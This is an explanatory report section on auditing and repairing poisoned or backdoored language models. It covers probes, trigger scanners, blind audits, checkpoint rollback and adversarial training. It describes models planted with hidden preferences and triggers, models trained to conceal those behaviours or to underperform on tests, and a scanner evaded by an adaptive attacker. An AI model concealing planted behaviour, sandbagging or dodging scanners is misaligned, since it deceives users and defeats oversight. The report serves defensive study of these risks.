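Draganov and colleagues tested audits on models they had poisoned with hidden preferences. One model always favoured Ronald Reagan, and in every evaluation a judge concluded from its answers to simple questions, such as "What's your favourite thing?", that something was wrong with the model. The judge said the same of a clean model 30% of the time, so an institution relying on this test would get many false alarms. The questions were much less effective on a model that favoured Catholicism only after a mention of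 Reagan. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished either poisoned model from the clean one.

Auditors with access to the weights can also use a probe, as in the experiments on role-playing. A linear probe reduces the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers a, to a single score:

score = d · a

Researchers obtain the direction d by comparing a model's activity in two contrasting situations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given one harmful and one harmless case, the probes scored the harmful one higher more than 99% of the time. These included some probes built from general contrasts that contained no hint of the trigger.

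The trigger still has to be present for a probe to detect it, so a probe is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting it beforehand. The economist's institute can't install a probe if it can access its model only through a supplier's website.

### Scanners that search for the trigger

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to recover the trigger. Models often memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner has the model generate text, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and internal attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial models.

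Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The rate matters because backdoored models are presumably rare. If r is the share of models with a backdoor, t the scanner's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, then

P(backdoor, given an alarm) = rt / [rt + (1 − r)f]

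If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a detector catches 88% of backdoored models but also flags 1% of clean ones, only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. An alarm alone would therefore be a reason to investigate a model rather than discard it.

Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase to recover. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a published trigger scanner on 18 models poisoned with the *PoisonForge* method, which makes a planted name appear in one kind of task. The scanner flagged none of them, and its typical score was slightly lower for the poisoned models than for clean ones. However, the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the planted content, so a person reading that text might have noticed the poisoning.

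Comparing the model with another can make such fragments easier to spot. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers let a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one text related to the backdoor, and it stood out when they measured how much the model's internal activity on each text differed from a comparison model's. An older copy of the model could serve as the comparison, which is another reason for an institution to keep one.

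*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another scanner, which calculates a score for every word fragment directly from the weights, without running the model. In two small models, it ranked part of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. But when the researchers acted as an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to keep that score low, the scanner missed both backdoors they tried, and both still worked every time. Tests against attackers who haven't prepared for a scanner are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against a state that can download it and practise evading it. *ToxScreen* (2026) should allow broader comparisons of scanners because it provides about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights.

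### How well do blind audits work?

In a blind audit, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a dislike of AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose their hidden behaviours.

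The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could write system prompts for the suspect model and talk with it, and it ended each audit by making ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another model wrote many openings of ordinary text, and the suspect model continued them outside the usual chat format, often revealing what it had learned in training.

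The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, models that had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confession. In that group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

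One of the hidden behaviours worked much like a trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Plain conversation rarely exposed this, but when the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up that clue and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits of the models that were trained less strongly against confessing.

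The tools that used only the model's text outperformed those that examined its internal activity. Banerjee and Aarne consider text-only tests unlikely to uncover backdoors, but this is compatible with the result because most of the 14 behaviours appear in ordinary use and none depends on a secret password. The best text-only tools also need control over the raw input, which a normal chat window doesn't allow.

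Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its scoring. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes another, in which a single audit team examined ten models and couldn't identify, with text-only access, the ones that were deliberately doing badly on tests. Several methods looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models those were.

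A real auditor would have a harder job than the agent in *AuditBench*. That agent knew that every model was hiding something, so it never had to recognize one that wasn't, and it could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. However, a more capable agent, or one with more time, might do considerably better.

### Finding the altered part and repairing it

An institution can often work out which part of its system was changed without knowing what the change was. Suppose the economist notices that her pension summaries favour the group. She can ask for a summary again in a new conversation, then from an account with an empty memory, then with the document store disconnected, then with the approved system prompt restored. If the slant disappears at one of these steps, the part she has just removed or replaced probably caused it. If the slant remains after every step, the cause is more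 likely to be in the weights or in instructions that the supplier adds. She should ask several times at each step, because answers vary even when nothing has changed.

The repair depends on where the change is. The costs below are rough estimates.

| What changed | Repair | Cost | How certain the repair is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Start a new one | Seconds | Very certain, if the assistant saved nothing |
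| Stored memory | Delete the false notes or the whole memory | Minutes, and perhaps the loss of genuine preferences | High after deleting everything; lower after picking out suspicious notes |
| System prompt | Restore the approved text | Minutes | High, if no other software adds instructions |
| Document store | Delete the files and the passages indexed from them | Minutes to days | High for the files found; unknown for any others |
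| Weights replaced by an intruder | Reload the approved weights and shut the intruder out | Hours | High, if the fingerprint matches |
| Fine-tuning data | Return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and repeat the later training with checked data | Days to weeks | High, if the checkpoint predates all the poison |
| Pretraining data | Remove the poison and retrain from before it entered | Up to months, on thousands of chips | Limited by how much of the poison the developer finds |

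Developers routinely return to an earlier version when the fault is recent and obvious, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. There appears to be no public case of a developer retraining a commercial model because of confirmed poisoning, so the last two rows are based on reasoning and laboratory work.

### Does further clean training remove planted behaviour?

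Developers would much prefer to train the existing model a little more on clean data than to repeat months of pretraining, and this sometimes works. Ordinary instruction tuning removed most of the planted company preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment, and examples aimed at the exact behaviour almost eliminated Souly and colleagues' German backdoor. But Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor remained almost intact after three stages of clean training. *SilentCall* cites a similar 2024 result, in which researchers built models that wrote harmful text in response to cues such as the stated year, and safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

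Broad slants can also be hard to remove. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), reports that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the political guidance in them.

More specialised training has done better. In latent adversarial training, the defender disturbs the model's internal activity in the most damaging way available and trains the model to behave well regardless:

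choose θ to minimise the largest value of L(h + δ, θ), for all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the weights, h the normal internal activity, δ the disturbance, ε its maximum size, and L a measure of how badly the model behaves. The method relies on some disturbances resembling the trigger's effect, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a version aimed at particular kinds of harm improved backdoor removal in the models tested. The defender still has to guess what kind of harm the attacker planted.

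If a model stops misbehaving in tests after any such repair, the repair may have removed the backdoor, or the tests may not have included the trigger. Restoring a checkpoint saved before the poisoning avoids this uncertainty, which is a strong reason to keep old checkpoints.

### What has to exist before the attack

A developer that discovers a trigger can search the checkpoints saved during training to find when the problem began. It can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the start of the problem, and repeat. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about log₂(1,000), or ten, rounds. The developer can then use the records of training batches to identify the data used to train the model between the last checkpoint that passed and the first that failed.

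A checkpoint that passes the tests may already have been trained on some poisoned data, but too little for the tests to detect. The developer should therefore return to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the first suspicious document, even if several later checkpoints also pass.

Storage limits how precise this search can be. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so 1,000 copies would take up 2,000 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints, logging changes to the data, and running automatic tests on every checkpoint during development. The saved test results would give investigators another way to work out when the model changed.

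The institute needs less. It could cover most of the routes open to the group by keeping dated copies of its system prompt, the source and time of each memory note, the upload history of its document store and the version of the model in use, provided that an intruder can't edit these records undetected. Regularly asking the assistant the same pension questions would show when the slant began. If the institute starts asking them only on Thursday, it can establish that the assistant is slanted, but not whether the slant began at the weekend or a year ago.

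It should also record which documents each answer drew on, because repairing a model doesn't correct what it has already written. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that is found, after nine months, to have been adding security flaws to software throughout the economy. By then nobody can tell which code is safe, and companies have to rewrite years of it. With a record of sources, the economist could find the summaries that used the group's pamphlets and check only those.
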